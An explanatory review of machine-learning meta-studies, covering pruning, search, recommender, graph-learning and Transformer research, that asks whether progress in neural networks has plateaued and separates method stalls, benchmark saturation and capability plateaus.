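# Do machine-learning meta-studies show that progress in neural networks is plateauing?

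## What the claim says and what a plateau could mean

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs get better at a task by adjusting themselves to examples. Much of it now relies on neural networks, which are large arrays of simple computing units, loosely modelled on brain cells, whose connections strengthen or weaken during training. Researchers track progress mainly through scores on shared tests called benchmarks, and in a typical paper they report that their new method beats an older one. In about 2019, several research groups began checking such reports in bulk. Some of the gains disappeared when these groups compared old and new methods fairly, and some commentators concluded that progress in neural networks was levelling off.

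Matthew Hutson brought these findings to a wide audience in May 2020 with a news report in the journal Science, "Core progress in AI has stalled in some fields". The studies he drew on included five from 2019 and 2020, each on a different topic. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues reviewed 81 papers on pruning, the removal of unneeded connections from a network to reduce the computation it needs, and could not tell how far the field had advanced (*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, 2020). Yang, Lu and colleagues found that the best published score on a standard test for search engines dated from 2009 (*Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, 2019). Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach reran seven neural systems for recommending products or films, and six of them often lost to simpler methods (*Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, 2019). Musgrave, Belongie and Lim judged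 the true gains in image retrieval "marginal at best" (*A Metric Learning Reality Check*, 2020). Rice, Wong and Kolter studied adversarial training, which hardens a network against inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it. They matched nearly all the later improvements by taking the older method and stopping its training early (*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, 2020).

Hutson credited the surge in AI to faster chips, more data and better algorithms, and questioned only part of the credit that goes to algorithms. He wrote that there was "no clear evidence of performance improvements over a 10-year period" in pruning. JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine, reprinted the passage as *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real*. *Running Fast, Standing Still*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, went further and said that pruning techniques "haven't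 improved in a decade". Blalock's group had made the weaker claim that the papers were too inconsistent to compare.

Other writers also broadened the claim. In *Some advances in AI have been exaggerated*, on the news site TechSpot, Knight asked whether AI was progressing "even substantially at all", though he kept Blalock's remark that some methods work "spectacularly well". In the December 2020 Scientific American column *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, the science writer John Horgan discussed Hutson's findings alongside disappointing start-ups and unrepeatable experiments, and ended by guessing that machines would never equal human intelligence. He also mentioned GPT-3, a program for reading and writing text that was alarming some observers at the time, but none of the five groups named above had tested it or anything like it.

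### What a meta-study is

A meta-study is a study whose data are other studies or many existing systems. Machine-learning researchers build them in three ways.

Some meta-studies, such as those by Blalock's and Yang's groups, collect the scores that papers report for a task and look for a trend. This covers many papers with little work, but every flaw in the papers carries over into the pooled data. Others rerun old and new methods on the same data with equal tuning, meaning an equally thorough search for each method's best settings. Rerunning removes unfair conditions but limits the sample size. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, for example, could reproduce only 7 of the 18 papers they started with.

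The remaining design fits trends across models. Researchers plot the scores of many finished AI systems against their release dates and look for the curve that best describes them. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, fitted eight candidate curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted results held back from the fitting. Such work directly addresses how fast the best systems are improving, but on its own it cannot show whether a rise came from a better method, more computing power or more data.

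The five studies named above from Hutson's report all pooled published numbers or reran methods. They are evidence about methods, and anyone who uses them as evidence about AI as a whole has to explain how one bears on the other.

Readers who know meta-analysis from medicine should expect something looser here. Henderson and Brunskill (2018), in *Distilling Information from a Flood*, urged their field to adopt the medical approach, which they trace back to 1904, when Simpson and Pearson combined separate figures on typhoid inoculation because the single samples were too small. In its usual modern form, reviewers decide beforehand which trials qualify and then average the results, giving precise trials more weight:

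pooled effect = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

Here yᵢ is the effect in trial i and SEᵢ is its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. Each trial has new patients, so chance errors tend to cancel as trials accumulate.

Machine-learning papers mostly share their test sets, whereas a new medical trial usually recruits new patients. Yang and colleagues drew scores from 109 papers that all used the same test collection, with 249 search topics, so any quirk of those topics affected all the scores. Shared tests make scores easier to compare than medical results usually are, but they also tempt researchers to adapt to the test. Musgrave and colleagues found that in most image-retrieval papers, researchers chose their settings by looking at test results.

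The same group found that most papers gave no confidence intervals, even when the claimed gain was only a few percentage points. Without standard errors, we can't calculate the weights in the formula above or judge whether a gain is due to chance. A score s on n questions has a standard error of about √(s(1−s)/n). If two systems score 95% and 97.5% on separate samples of 200 questions, the gap is about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance. With 1,000 questions each, the same gap is nearly three standard errors, which would rarely arise by chance.

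Machine-learning researchers pick their own baseline, the older or simpler method against which they compare a new one, whereas a written protocol normally fixes what the control group receives in a drug trial. Researchers can also tune the baseline as much or as little as they like, and they have an incentive to beat it. For that reason, Henderson and Brunskill expect pooled baseline scores to understate what the baselines can do. Zico Kolter, a co-author of the adversarial-training study, made a similar point in Hutson's report. As Knight relays it, researchers are more motivated to invent and tweak a new algorithm than to tune an existing one. A paper can therefore report a new state of the art, the best result on record for a task, only because its researchers did not tune the older methods enough.

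These habits mostly inflate reported gains, so many of those gains plausibly vanish in a fair rerun. The habits give less reason to trust a flat trend in pooled numbers, because scores this noisy and inconsistent can hide a real improvement as well as create a false one.

### Three meanings of "plateau"

A *method stall* occurs when new methods for a task no longer beat older ones in a fair comparison. *Benchmark saturation* occurs when scores on a test stop rising or stop separating the best models, usually because the scores are near the maximum. A *capability plateau* would mean that frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date, improve much more slowly than before, or stop improving, on a scale that still has room for higher scores.

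*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation more narrowly. It calls a benchmark saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the models only have similar scores, the paper calls this stagnation, which may come from noise, an insensitive test, or a weakness that current models share and a later kind of model overcomes.

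Each event can happen alone. Suppose developers build systems that name the bird in a photograph and test them on 1,000 pictures. Twenty of the pictures are mislabeled, so the practical ceiling on accuracy is 98%.

Suppose researchers publish ten new training formulas in a year. Somebody reruns them with equal tuning, and all ten score 70% on a test, the same as a formula from a decade earlier. A company then uses the old formula to train a larger network on a hundred times as many photographs, and scores 85%. Methods have stalled, but the best system has improved and scores on the test can still rise.

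A few years later, the best system scores 98%, and so does its successor, which uses a new training method. On a harder test, with young birds in poor light, the older system scores 30% and the successor 55%. The first test is saturated, but ability is still rising because of the better method.

Then money runs short, and companies halve their spending on computing power every year. Researchers also find a way each year to reach the same score with half the computing power, so the best score on the harder test stays at 55%. This is a capability plateau, even though methods keep improving and the test still leaves room for higher scores.

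The studies that Hutson gathered resemble the first year of this story. They would have wider implications if the stall were general, because better algorithms are one of his three sources of progress, and without them all progress would have to come from chips and data. But a handful of topics can't establish a general stall. They also aren't a random sample. Yang's group set out to test an existing complaint about neural search methods, and Ferrari Dacrema's group cited earlier doubts about neural recommenders.

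### Why the unit matters

If three successive systems answer 90%, 95% and 97.5% of a test's questions correctly, whether progress is slowing depends on how one expresses the scores. The gain in accuracy shrinks from 5 to 2.5 percentage points, but the error rate halves each time.

| Unit | First system | Second system | Third system | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | Gains shrink: 5 points, then 2.5 |
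| Error | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | Halves each time |
| Log-odds | 2.20 | 2.94 | 3.66 | Rises almost evenly |
| Steps completed at 50% success | 6.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | Roughly doubles each time |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, ln(p/(1−p)) for an accuracy p. At 90% accuracy, a system gets nine answers right for each wrong one, so its log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.20. At 95% the ratio is 19 to one, and at 97.5% it is 39 to one. Near 100% accuracy, each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the ratio, which adds a nearly constant amount to the log-odds.

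The last row comes from a formula in Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Suppose a system gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes t steps with probability pᵗ, and the length at which it succeeds half the time is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

By the same formula, the length of feasible tasks doubles from one step to two, then four, eight and sixteen, as accuracy per step rises from 50% to about 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. A plot of only those percentages would flatten out while the length of feasible tasks grew exponentially.

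Sinha and colleagues found the same kind of gap in an experiment. They gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and had the models keep a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, so a one-turn test would have rated them about equal. Over many turns, the larger models kept the total correct for much longer. The formula's assumptions did not hold in the experiment, because accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because models that had seen their own earlier mistakes made more of them. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected by seeing their earlier mistakes. The formula therefore illustrates how small gains compound, but it predicts poorly how long a task a particular model can manage.

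The right row of the table to use depends on the purpose. A clerk who checks every answer in a batch of 1,000 has 50 fewer corrections to make after the first upgrade and only 25 fewer after the second, so the clerk's returns diminish. A manager who wants to hand over long jobs without supervision can roughly double their length with each upgrade.

Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, objects on these grounds to reading speed-ups and inflection points off benchmark charts, because the arithmetic is meaningless unless the scores have natural units, and most do not. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further. To say that AI is "hitting the wall", one needs a scale on which each unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat, and he argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Using log-odds does not solve the problem,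 since it assumes that doubling the ratio of right to wrong answers means the same thing at every level. If Lewis is right, claims that progress has slowed or sped up are only as good as the choice of scale behind them. Such claims are more credible when measures built in different ways agree.

### What would count as evidence

Strong evidence for a method stall would come from a rerun in which people with no stake in the outcome give old and new methods the same data, computing power and tuning, and find no difference in results beyond what chance would explain. A flat trend in published scores is weaker evidence, for the reasons already given. One newer method that keeps a clear lead over a well-tuned baseline across several datasets is enough to refute the claim for that task.

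Saturation is easier to establish. The top scores must differ by no more than chance would explain and be close to the highest score the test allows, after discounting its faulty questions. A new model that scores clearly higher disproves saturation. If the leading models cluster at 40%, it remains unclear whether the test is saturated, and the cause may lie in the test or in the models.

A capability plateau requires the most evidence. Successive frontier models would have to gain less per year than their predecessors did, on several measures that still have room for improvement, in more than one unit, and for long enough that a gap between releases could not explain it. A steady or rising pace on such measures is evidence against a plateau, provided the analysis could have detected a slowdown. Most of the eight curves that Epoch AI fitted could only hold steady or steepen, but two, made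 of separate straight lines, could also show a slowdown. In April 2026 the group reported strong evidence of a speed-up on three of its four measures and a constant pace on the fourth. The three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, so the result is evidence against a plateau in those fields. Epoch AI cautions that tasks without such easy checks may not have sped up in the same way.

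## Studies that pool published results

Yang and colleagues searched eleven journals and conferences for papers published from 2005 to 2018 that had tested a search method on the Robust04 document collection. They examined 130 papers and could use 109. From each of the 109, they copied the new method's best score and its baseline's score.

The next step is matching. Two scores belong on the same chart only if the researchers used the same dataset, the same metric and similar conditions. Yang's group used average precision, which is high when a search system puts relevant documents near the top of its list. For one search topic with R relevant documents, the formula is

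AP = (1/R) Σ P(k)

The sum runs over every rank k at which a relevant document appears, and P(k) is the share of relevant documents among the first k. If a topic has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth, its average precision is (1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Researchers publish the mean of these scores over all topics.

Finally, a meta-study plots the pooled scores by year alongside fixed reference scores. Robust04 comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event where teams run their search systems on the same documents. Its reference scores are those of the best entry in 2004, 0.333, and the median entry for short queries, 0.258. If the field is advancing, scores in later papers should rise further above both.

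### When the numbers do not match

The matching step failed for pruning research because too few papers tested the same network on the same dataset. Blalock and colleagues collected 81 papers, two of them classics from the early 1990s and the rest from 2010 onwards. These papers reported results on 49 datasets and 132 network designs, in 195 combinations, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. Three of the six most common combinations used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that simple models already classify with over 99% accuracy, which leaves almost no room for a better method to improve on them.

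The metrics also varied. Some researchers used "pruned %" for the share of connections they had removed, and others used it for the share they had kept. Papers reported 371 million, 724 million or 1.5 billion operations for the same network, AlexNet. To chart the results, Blalock's group had to treat every paper as if it had started from a network of the median size for its design. Only 37 of the 81 papers had results for any of the four most common combinations outside MNIST. In those charts, later methods did not consistently beat earlier ones, which Hutson's report described as a lack of clear evidence for improvement.

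More than a quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any other pruning method, and another quarter compared theirs with only one.

Blalock's group then pruned more than 800 networks themselves, using five simple rules for choosing which connections to cut. The ranking of the rules depended on the metric. Choosing the weakest connections across the whole network gave better accuracy for a given size than choosing them layer by layer, but worse accuracy for a given theoretical speed. At one setting, the same rule ended at 88% accuracy in one run and 61% in another because the training examples came in a different random order. Starting from a different trained copy of the same network also changed which rule looked better. Many researchers try to correct for the starting network by reporting the change in accuracy instead of the accuracy itself, but the experiment showed that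 this does not work.

Showing that a field has made no progress requires measurements precise enough to establish that old and new methods perform almost equally well. Pruning methods often changed accuracy by much less than one percentage point, and the choice of how to retrain the network afterwards affected the results almost as much as the choice of pruning method. A real gain or loss of half a point could go unnoticed in the paper's charts. The paper therefore supports the claim that progress cannot be determined, but not the claim that there has been none.

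It does contain some firm findings. Many methods shrink a network considerably with little or no loss of accuracy, and for heavy pruning many of them beat cutting connections at random. But switching to a better network design generally helped more than pruning the old one, so even a proven stall in pruning would have said little about how efficient networks were becoming. The comparison problem was still a live topic in January 2023, when a paper appeared under the title *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*

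### A stall that ended

Search research allows a better test of the plateau claim because its papers share test collections and enough time has passed to see whether the stall lasted.

Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues began the dispute with *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009). They studied ad hoc retrieval, in which a system ranks a fixed collection of documents for a new query, and found little evidence of improvement over a decade, although dozens of papers had reported gains. Their workshop paper from the same year, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, covers 108 papers from two conferences. On one collection, the free search program Terrier scored 0.248, which beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. Scores did rise steadily on one task, a web-search task from 2003, so their method could detect improvement.

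Armstrong's group blamed weak baselines for the way many statistically significant gains could add up to no overall improvement. Two techniques may use the same clue in the text, so that each helps a plain system but the second adds nothing to a system that already has the first. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) tested this on 101 existing search runs in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*. They modified 71 of the runs with techniques for making results more varied, and for the other 30 they used another group's results with a technique based on grammar. The weak runs often improved significantly, but the strong ones almost never did, and many of them got significantly worse.

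Kharazmi and colleagues also found that part of the plateau came from putting unlike results on one chart. Armstrong's charts mixed short queries of a few words with long ones that described the topic in full, and the record line usually came from a system that had used the long version. When Kharazmi's group looked at short queries alone, published methods had beaten the TREC record more than once on every collection they replotted, and on two collections most of the methods had beaten it.

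In December 2018 Jimmy Lin, a search researcher at the University of Waterloo, renewed the complaint, this time about neural networks. He quoted the verdict of Armstrong's group and pointed to two recent neural papers whose results were no better than a well-tuned keyword search (Lin, 2018). Yang's study, which Lin co-authored, followed within months. In 36 of the 109 papers (33%), the baseline scored below the median TREC entry from 2004. In 65 papers (60%), even the best result was below that of RM3, a keyword method that adds related words to the query, with its default settings. Only six papers beat the best entry from 2004. The best of the 18 neural papers reached 0.3278, below the 2009 record of 0.3686.

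The group also used five neural models to reorder the results of a tuned RM3 search. Four made no significant difference. The fifth significantly raised average precision, from 0.303 to 0.315, but this was still far below the record.

Yang's group did most of this counting in January 2019, the same month that a system built on BERT greatly raised the best score on a test called MS MARCO. BERT, which Google had already released, is a language model that learns from a large body of general text before anyone trains it for a particular task. In MS MARCO, systems must find a passage that answers a question. A system scores 1 on a question if the first relevant passage is at the top of its list, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to tenth place. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) reports an average of 0.165 for keyword search, 0.281 for the best system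 on 2 January, a neural hybrid, and 0.359 for a BERT system on 7 January.

The jump on MS MARCO carried over, at least in part, to Robust04, which has far less training data. Dai and Callan found in *Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling* (2019) that BERT beat their baselines on Robust04 by 10% with short queries and by 20% with queries written as full sentences. Neither margin is measured against the 2009 record.

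A year after his complaint, Lin published *The neural hype, justified!* to "publicly recant" his "heretical beliefs". In a Japanese commentary on the piece, Keyaki (2022) explains that Lin had accepted the gains from BERT and related models as large and real.

Lin's finding held up in 2020, when Yates and colleagues repeated the comparison with more of the older neural models and entirely different code. Most of those models still failed to beat keyword search when trained only on the small public dataset. The stall was real for the methods in the pool, but it ended because of a method from outside the pool, which language-processing researchers had developed for other purposes. One case cannot show how often stalls end this way, but it does show that a sound finding that methods have stalled can be a poor forecast.

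### Weak baselines and missing failures

A weak baseline can do the most damage when the competing method is the product of decades of engineering. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed attempts to speed up solving the partial differential equations that describe how fluids such as water, air or plasma move. Standard programs typically divide space into a grid and compute the flow step by step. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer.

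This trade-off makes it easy to report an impressive speedup. Researchers can run a standard program on a fine grid, train a neural network to give a rougher answer, and announce that the network is a thousand times faster. But the standard program would also have been much faster on a coarse grid, so, as McGreivy and Hakim remark, this kind of comparison can make a program orders of magnitude faster than itself. They therefore say a fair comparison must be made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and against an efficient program for the equation in question.

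McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared the speed of a learned solver with that of a standard one. In 76 the researchers claimed to do better, in four they reported doing worse, and in two the outcome was similar or mixed. Of the 76 claims of success, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 had a strong baseline. The claims with strong baselines tended to be smaller. McGreivy and Hakim graded the articles themselves, which leaves room for judgment, but they counted unclear cases as passes.

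They also redid ten of the comparisons, mainly from highly cited articles on fairly simple problems. In nine of the ten, the stronger baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the original, and in seven it beat the learned solver. The speed-up reported in the most cited article fell from about a thousand times to seven. A solver that its makers had described as 12 times faster than the standard method turned out to be 35 to 500 times slower.

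Pooling also misses results that researchers never publish. In a random sample of articles from the same field, McGreivy and Hakim found 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad results. Of these, 220 mentioned only good results and none mentioned only bad ones.

To examine reporting bias, McGreivy and Hakim also looked at physics-informed neural networks, another family of learned solvers, which specialists know to be slower than standard programs at this task. Only 7 of 60 such articles (12%) compared speed or computing requirements with those of a standard program, and only 5 mentioned the comparison in the abstract. Of the 76 articles that claimed success, 61 (80%) mentioned it in the abstract. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the group of 76 included only articles with a speed comparison. That selection does not affect the low figure for the slower solvers, but McGreivy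 and Hakim describe their case for reporting bias as evidence, not proof.

If the review is right, most of the reported lead of learned solvers over standard programs was not real, at least up to April 2023, when its search ended. The review did not address whether learned solvers improved between 2018 and 2023.

### Graph learning in 2026

*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) applies the method on a much larger scale by using language models to copy the results. Graph learning makes predictions about linked items, such as papers that cite one another or atoms in a molecule. Ritzert started from a few known papers and followed citations in both directions. One language model screened titles and abstracts to remove papers on other subjects. Another matched tables to datasets, then extracted the numbers one dataset at a time. By 15 October 2026, the collection held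 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers.

Ritzert used the pooled results to compare the scores in each paper with those already published. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one score was significantly below an earlier score for the same method on the same dataset.

"Significantly" refers here to Welch's t-test, which compares two averages whose spread may differ:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

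Each x̄ is a method's average score over several training runs, s is the standard deviation of those scores and n is the number of runs. Suppose a method scores 80% in one paper and 81% in another, both with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. With four runs each, t is about 1.8, short of the 2.4 needed for significance at the 5% level. With ten runs each, t is 2.8 and the threshold falls to 2.1, so the same gap is significant. When the number of runs is unknown, Ritzert assumes four, which makes the test stricter if the real number was higher.

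The fallback rules are looser. If only one of the two papers gives a standard deviation, Ritzert treats the score without one as exact and checks whether it lies outside the other's 95% confidence interval. If neither gives one, Ritzert counts any difference as significant. About one paper in five reports no standard deviations. Ritzert also does not correct for the number of comparisons. The collection has about 31 results per paper. If each result faced one independent test with a 2.5% risk of wrongly looking too low, about 54% of papers would contain at least one false alarm. The number of tests per paper varies, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows that chance alone can produce a large count of papers with at least one low score.

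The figures for individual results are more informative. Of the results Ritzert could compare, 16.8% were significantly below an earlier score for the same method. That is well above 2.5%, though some of the excess is probably luck, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how well a method performs.

The shortfalls also matter in size. Ritzert measured how much of a method's distance to the best score on the dataset disappears when its best published score replaces the one in the paper:

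|paper score − best published score| / |paper score − state of the art|

If a paper reports 70% for a baseline, someone else has got 76% from the same baseline and the state of the art is 80%, the shortfall is 6 points out of a 10-point gap, a ratio of 6/10. The ratio was at least one half in 38.5% of the cases with a shortfall, and in 75% of such cases on a group of newer datasets built to test long-range connections. A simple network holds the best result on one of these newer datasets, although the researchers who introduced the dataset had reported a much worse result for that network.

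#### Results that do not belong together

All of this assumes that two results under the same name come from the same method. A standard graph network may or may not include shortcuts between its layers, for instance, and Ritzert's system files "GCN", "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)" together. If the higher score came from a modified version or an easier test procedure, a baseline that was run properly looks neglected. Kharazmi's group found the same kind of error in the search charts, where long and short queries shared a plot. Ritzert screens out mismatched metrics and outliers, but says that even people find it hard to judge whether results are compatible.

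In a check against ten papers that Ritzert had annotated by hand, 99.2% of the results the system extracted were correct, but it found only 63.9% of the results it should have found. The 99.2% does not show that the extracted results are compatible, because Ritzert removed the rows known to be incompatible before calculating it. The missing results probably bias the count the other way, because a shortfall goes unnoticed if the better score for a baseline is among them.

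#### Networks that ignore the graph

Ritzert also compared the methods in each paper with a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network that reads the description of each item and ignores the links between items. On several old datasets, the links seem to add little. The best known perceptron beat every other kind of method in 57.3% of the papers with results on Cornell, a small collection of linked web pages. Ritzert used the best perceptron score from any date, which some of those researchers could not have known about, so the comparison is better evidence about the dataset than about their diligence.

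Researchers still use such datasets. Of the 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five groups of benchmarks, 42.4% used the group that includes Cornell. A flat trend on Cornell could mean that graph methods had stalled, or just that they are of no use on this test.

Other researchers share Ritzert's concerns. In 2025 Bechler-Speicher and colleagues argued that poor benchmarks would make graph learning lose relevance. They cited a dataset of enzymes on which the supposed state of the art had fallen from one paper to the next. Since existing methods do not get worse over time, researchers must have been overlooking earlier results or failing to reproduce them. In 2026 Katsman, Lou and Gilbert re-examined when the graph is necessary at all, and also found that plain perceptrons performed surprisingly well.

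### Why pooled tables give no speed

Weak baselines distort the measured difference between a new method and an old one, but progress over time depends on how the best achievable score changes from year to year. If every baseline in graph learning were five points too low, the field could still be improving quickly or not at all, and Ritzert's 67.1% is compatible with both. Pooling published results is good at exposing inflated gains and scattered comparisons, which are reasons to discount the claims in individual papers.

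A chart of the best score each year comes closer to measuring the speed of progress, but only for the systems in the pool. Yang's group chose to study search methods that researchers could train on public data. Several of the neural methods had done better with large private datasets, including records of users' clicks, which normally only companies could obtain. The strongest search systems of 2019 may well have been running inside those companies, and a survey of conference papers would have missed them.

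## Studies that rerun rival methods under equal conditions

A rerun study produces all its own scores, so it doesn't rely on published results obtained under different conditions. Researchers use the same data and equal tuning for every method. Ideally, they also give every method the same network and repeat each run with several random seeds, which are numbers that fix a program's random choices, such as the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. Any remaining difference should come from the methods or from chance, and the repeats show how much chance contributes.

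The choice of network alone can produce a large gain. Musgrave and colleagues describe a widely cited image-retrieval paper from 2017 that used the ResNet50 network, while its rivals had used the older GoogleNet. On a set of bird photographs, before any training for the task, ResNet50 returned a bird of the right species as its top result for 48.7% of queries, against 41.1% for GoogleNet, so the new method started more than seven points ahead.

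### How false gains arise

Suppose researchers try ten methods that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and that scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. They run each method once and publish the best result. Its expected score is

E[best] = μ + c₁₀σ = 80 + 1.54 × 0.5 ≈ 80.8%

Suppose ten methods all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their scores vary from run to run following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If researchers run each method once, the best score is about 80.8% on average. The winner then shows an expected gain of 0.8 points over an equally accurate baseline that was also run once, although no method is better than any other. With 50 methods, the expected best score rises to about 81.1%. A fresh run of the winner would score 80% on average. If the researchers average ten runs of each of the ten methods before choosing,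 the expected best score is only about 80.2%.

Unequal tuning can distort comparisons far more. *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that learn from only tens or hundreds of pictures per category. Tuning a plain classifier raised its accuracy by about 13 points over its default settings. Most earlier papers had compared their new methods with an untuned or poorly tuned version of that classifier. When Brigato's group tuned both the plain classifier and ten specialised methods from 2017 to 2021 on five datasets, only one specialised method, from 2019, clearly beat the plain classifier.

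Researchers disagree about what equal treatment requires. Some keep all settings fixed and change only the method, which takes little compute and shows whether the method helps without its own tuning. But this favors the baseline if someone originally chose the settings to suit it. Others tune each method separately, which takes more compute and makes the result depend on the range of settings they search.

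Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, conceded that supporters of a losing method can always find fault with a comparison run under equal conditions, sometimes with good reason. They instead proposed a contest in which entrants submit a training algorithm together with its tuning procedure, and the organisers time how long training takes to reach a set error rate on fixed hardware, across tasks such as speech recognition and translation. In trials with eight popular algorithms and tens of thousands of tuning runs, they still found clear gaps between methods under fair comparison.

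### Early reruns

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned simple recommendation methods more than neural ones. They tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple method but generally kept the settings that the neural systems' inventors had published. This is defensible because the inventors had usually chosen those settings for the same datasets, but more tuning might have helped some of the neural systems.

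Tuning cannot explain all the failures. On a dataset of product ratings, one neural system put the right item among its top five suggestions for 42% of users. Recommending the most popular items to everyone did so for 54%. Another system had a huge lead on a film dataset, but only with the split between training and test data that its inventors had shared. When Ferrari Dacrema's group split the data at random, as the original paper had described, the system did worse than recommending the most popular films.

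New neural systems can improve on older ones without overtaking simpler methods. In one pair of systems, the newer always beat the older, but in most cases a simple method beat both. Only one neural system consistently beat the simple methods, by 10% to 20%. Its lead over a well-tuned linear model was at most 5%, and on one of the measures it had no lead.

In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) extended the group's earlier work to 12 reproducible systems and found that simple methods could outperform 11 of them. They spoke of "a certain level of stagnation". All 12 systems came from conferences held between 2015 and 2018, so the verdict applies only to that short period.

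Musgrave and colleagues came closer to equal conditions. They compared 14 training methods for image retrieval, all on the same network. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings on data kept apart from the test set, then trained the network ten times with the best settings. The table shows the share of queries for which the top result was correct, for five of the methods.

| Method | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
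|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2% | 79.1% | 72.7% |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3% | 85.5% | 75.8% |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5% | 85.4% | 76.2% |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2% | 78.5% | 72.6% |

Many papers had claimed to double the accuracy of the contrastive method, but the scores they reported for it were far too low. Some of those scores seem to go back to a 2016 paper whose program learned from only half as many pairs of pictures as there were pictures in a batch, so a batch of 32 would have supplied 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Later researchers mostly copied the low scores instead of running the contrastive method themselves.

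Musgrave's group called the trend from 2006 to 2019 relatively flat, but the table also shows some real progress. CosFace and ArcFace beat the contrastive method by about three to four points on cars and products, far more than the margins of error, although they do not beat it on birds. Both came from face recognition, and image-retrieval researchers had consistently left such methods out of their comparisons. The evidence therefore supports the view that progress was much slower than published claims implied, but did not stop completely.

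In adversarial training, which teaches networks to resist altered pictures, rival methods had been compared after stopping training at different points. Rice and colleagues found that networks became less resistant if training went on too long. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the original method's error rate under attack fell to 43.2% and then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. TRADES, a well-known newer method, had a published error rate of 43.4%, which its inventors had measured early in training. When Rice's group ran TRADES to the end, its error rate rose to 50.6%. When they stopped the original method early and used the same network and attack as the TRADES paper, the original method's error rate was 42.3%.

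Rice's group did find that networks resisted attacks better when they were larger or when they learned from an additional 500,000 pictures without human labels. With a smaller network, the extra pictures cut the error rate from about 47% to 40%. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), researchers added 20 million artificial pictures from an image generator. With that much data, networks performed best at the end of training, so early stopping mattered much less. The 2020 finding was correct for the data researchers used at the time, but it did not set a limit on how resistant networks could become.

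### Changes to the Transformer

The Transformer is the network design behind nearly all large language models, so a stall in its progress would matter more than one in image retrieval. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 variations of it, mostly without changing the settings. Their standard model had 223 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns. They trained each variant on web text, then on tests of language understanding, summarising and question answering. They also trained each one separately on English-to-German translation.

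Most variants brought no meaningful improvement. To check for errors in its own code, Narang's group asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review it. The six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. The group also tried to improve one variant, the Universal Transformer, by testing 25 different configurations. Its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, fell from 2.40 to 2.265, but the standard Transformer reached 2.182 after the same number of training steps.

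Some changes lowered the final loss. SwiGLU, a different formula for the calculations inside each layer, cut it from 1.838 to 1.789 without extra computation. RMSNorm, a simpler way to keep the numbers inside a network in a suitable range, cut it to 1.821 and made training faster. The largest gain came from a mixture-of-experts model, which has many specialised parts but uses only a few at a time. It reached 1.758 with about five times as many parameters and nearly the same amount of computation.

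Developers later adopted these changes, and by 2026 SwiGLU and RMSNorm were part of the usual baseline for new experiments. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, started from that baseline and repeated the exercise with 19 changes, nearly all of them newer, on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The researchers kept the settings fixed and compared average scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

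The baseline scored 48.3%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points over three runs. Six changes seemed to help, six seemed to hurt, and seven made no difference beyond noise. With 19 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 62% (1 − 0.95¹⁹), so Zhao's group divided the threshold by 19, which is called the Bonferroni correction. Two improvements remained significant: Softpick, with a gain of 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, with 0.7.

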